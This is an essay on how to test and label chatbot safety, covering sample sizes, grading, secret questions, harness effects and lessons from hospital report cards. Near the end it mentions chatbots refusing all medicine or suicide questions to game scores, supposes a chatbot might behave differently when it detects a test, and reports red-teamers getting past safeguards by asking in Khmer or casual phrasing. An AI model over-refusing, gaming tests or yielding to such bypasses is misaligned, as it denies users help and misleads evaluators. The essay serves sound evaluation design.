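Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two chatbots' true rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so testers would wrongly report a difference between two equally safe chatbots 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, *n* is about 23,500, and the testers would expect only about 24 harmful answers from A and 47 from B.

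| True rates of harmful answers | Conversations per chatbot |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% and 0.12% | 431,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

A company might prefer to advertise that its chatbot gave no harmful answers in 3,000 test conversations. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer in 0.1 per cent of conversations would have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving the same result. The advertised chatbot's true rate is therefore probably below about 0.1 per cent, but it may not be zero. A rival with the same test result could have a true rate ten times higher or lower.

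The first row of the table suggests a method that needs fewer conversations. If testers use difficult conversations in which chatbots often fail, they can detect a doubling of the failure rate with about 200. Crash testers do something similar when they drive a car into a barrier, since watching ordinary journeys would take far too long. However, a failure rate on difficult conversations doesn't measure how often an ordinary user will come to harm, so researchers would have to check whether the chatbots that do better on the hard test also do better in everyday use.

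The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. Ten versions of one question about sleeping pills provide less information than ten unrelated questions, because a chatbot that fails one version will probably fail others. Testers who wrote 2,350 questions and asked each in ten slightly different ways would have 23,500 conversations, but much less evidence than 23,500 independent conversations would provide.

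Comparing many chatbots also makes false differences more likely. Ten chatbots can be paired in 45 ways, so even if all ten were equally safe, testers using a 5 per cent significance level would expect to find about two false differences. They can use a stricter level, but they would then need roughly 50,000 conversations for each chatbot.

A label could show this uncertainty. Suppose chatbot A gives 12 harmful answers in 10,000 conversations and chatbot B gives 18. The plausible range is about 6 to 21 for A and 11 to 28 for B, and a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally safe. Putting both in the same band would be fairer than ranking A above B.

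### Who grades the answers

At five minutes per conversation, a person would need almost 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to grade 23,500 conversations for each chatbot. A doctor or a lawyer would have to grade some of the answers. The hypothetical developer with a $150 million safety programme could easily afford this, though it would be expensive for a consumer magazine.

An AI grader would be cheaper, but even small grading errors matter when harmful answers are rare. Suppose it misses 10 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. The measured rates would be about 0.59 per cent for A and 0.68 per cent for B. B gives harmful answers twice as often as A, but its measured rate would be only 15 per cent higher, and the testers would need more than 120,000 conversations per chatbot to detect the difference.

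People can fix most of this by reviewing only the answers the AI flags. In a test of 23,500 conversations, that would be about 140 answers from A and 160 from B. If the reviewers removed all the false alarms, the measured rates would be 0.09 and 0.18 per cent. These are slightly too low, because the AI still missed some harmful answers, but B's rate is again twice A's. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the answers the AI passed, in case it misses a larger share of one company's harmful answers than another's.

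The graders also need a definition of harm. If a chatbot suggests a slightly excessive dose of vitamin C, some graders might call the answer harmful while others call it merely wrong. Two graders could separately grade the same sample of answers without knowing which chatbot gave each one, and the testers could publish how often the two graders agreed.

Some harmful answers are also much worse than others. Suppose A gives 20 mildly harmful answers and two that could kill someone, while B gives eight and four. If a potentially fatal answer counts five times as much as a mild one, B looks slightly safer, with 28 points of harm to A's 30. If it counts ten times as much, A looks safer, with 40 points to B's 48. As with developers' scorecards, the choice of weights can decide which comes out ahead. But here the most serious answers are so few that the difference between two and four could easily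 be chance. Testers could partly avoid these problems by publishing a separate figure for potentially fatal answers.

Companies shouldn't grade their own chatbots or choose the laboratory that does. IMDA or a consumer organisation could assign chatbots to laboratories at random and pay for the tests from a common fee. A second laboratory could regrade some of the answers, and companies could appeal against particular grades without learning which other questions were in the test.

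### Keeping the test secret and up to date

The test questions have to be secret, or at least new each time, so that companies can't prepare for them as carmakers did for crash tests. Secrecy is difficult because a chatbot usually runs on the company's own computers, so the company has a copy of each question as soon as testers ask it. Testers can use ordinary accounts, spread the test over several weeks and retire questions after using them. They can also publish the retired questions so that outsiders can judge whether the test was reasonable.

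Testing through ordinary accounts also makes it harder for a company to treat testers differently. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A chatbot might behave differently if it detected a test, even if nobody had designed it to. Testers could check for this by comparing its answers in realistic conversations with its answers in obvious tests.

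Every figure needs a date and a version, because the next update could make it wrong. Running the full test of 23,500 conversations every month would take 282,000 conversations a year for each chatbot. Testers could instead run a smaller check of about 2,900 conversations after each update, which would usually detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent but would probably miss a rise to 0.2. They could repeat the full test once or twice a year, or sooner if users report a new problem.

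The card could then show the date of the last full test, and the figure could expire, as Singapore's device labels do. IMDA already asks for a revision date, but a company can revise a card without retesting the chatbot, so the card should list the two dates separately.

### How the test conditions change the score

Two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, are an extreme example, although the test measures ability rather than safety. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

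The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score, 37.3 points short of perfect, came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. The higher score, 0.1 points short of perfect, came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to help the model manage information during long tasks.

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize treats the score on the standard harness as the fair comparison between models, while the other better shows what Astra can do with software built to suit it. But a customer who saw Astra's 99.9 per cent beside a rival's score on the standard harness would badly misjudge the gap between the two models.

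Safety testers face the same choice. They can test the bare model or the finished chatbot with its filters, instructions and memory. The finished chatbot is the better choice for a customer's card because it is what the customer will use. A business that plans to build its own product on the model may need figures for both. The free and paid versions may also need separate tests if they use different models or safeguards.

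The language of a test also matters. Teo described a challenge in January 2026 in which more than 80 experts from across Asia tried to get past AI applications' safeguards. Some teams found that an application refused a harmful request in English but answered it in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Others got past the safeguards with casual local phrasing where a formal request had failed. A score from a test in formal English could therefore mislead customers in Singapore who write in other languages or less formally.

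Testers also have to decide how long each conversation lasts. A chatbot might respond well to a single message about self-harm but become less careful after two hours of talking. If every test conversation has only one question, the score won't reflect that risk, which matters most for people who depend on companion chatbots.

### What hospital report cards got wrong

Hospitals' experience is a reason for caution about publishing how much harm each chatbot causes in real use, even though this might seem better than running artificial tests. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass patients.

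A surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them than an equally good surgeon who accepts only healthier ones. The states therefore adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were. But surgeons can see signs of frailty that aren't in the records used for the adjustment. Suppose the records give a group of patients a 10 per cent risk of death, while the surgeon can tell that half have a 5 per cent risk and half 15 per cent. If she operates only on the first half, her death rate falls to 5 per cent while her predicted rate stays at 10, so she looks twice as good without having improved.

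*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) examined whether this happened, using national records of elderly heart patients. The records included patients who didn't have surgery, which mattered because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. If the study had covered only surgical patients, better results could have come from operating on healthier people rather than from better surgery.

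Dranove and colleagues compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states before and after the report cards. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, which suggests that doctors and hospitals were avoiding difficult cases. One benefit was that patients became better matched to hospitals. But overall, treatment costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

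Chatbots also serve different people. In the invented example below, chatbot A is popular with people who want to discuss their health or distress, while B's users mostly want help with office work.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations on sensitive subjects | 20% | 2% |
| Harmful answers in sensitive conversations | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful answers in other conversations | 0.02% | 0.04% |
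| Harmful answers overall | 0.22% | 0.08% |

A's rate of harm is half of B's in both kinds of conversation, but its overall rate is almost three times as high. If 10 per cent of each chatbot's conversations were on sensitive subjects, the overall rates would be about 0.12 per cent for A and 0.24 per cent for B. This correction requires data on what people discuss with each chatbot, which the companies have and would need to share without exposing anyone's conversations. It may also miss differences within a category, just as the hospital records missed signs of frailty.

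Giving every chatbot the same test keeps differences between their users from affecting the results, but a company could still score well by making its chatbot refuse every question about medicines or suicide. The rate of harmful answers would fall, but someone asking whether two medicines are safe together would get no help. Testers should therefore publish how often a chatbot refuses reasonable requests alongside how often it gives harmful answers. They could also grade a refusal as harmful when the user clearly needed an urgent answer, such as what to do after an overdose.
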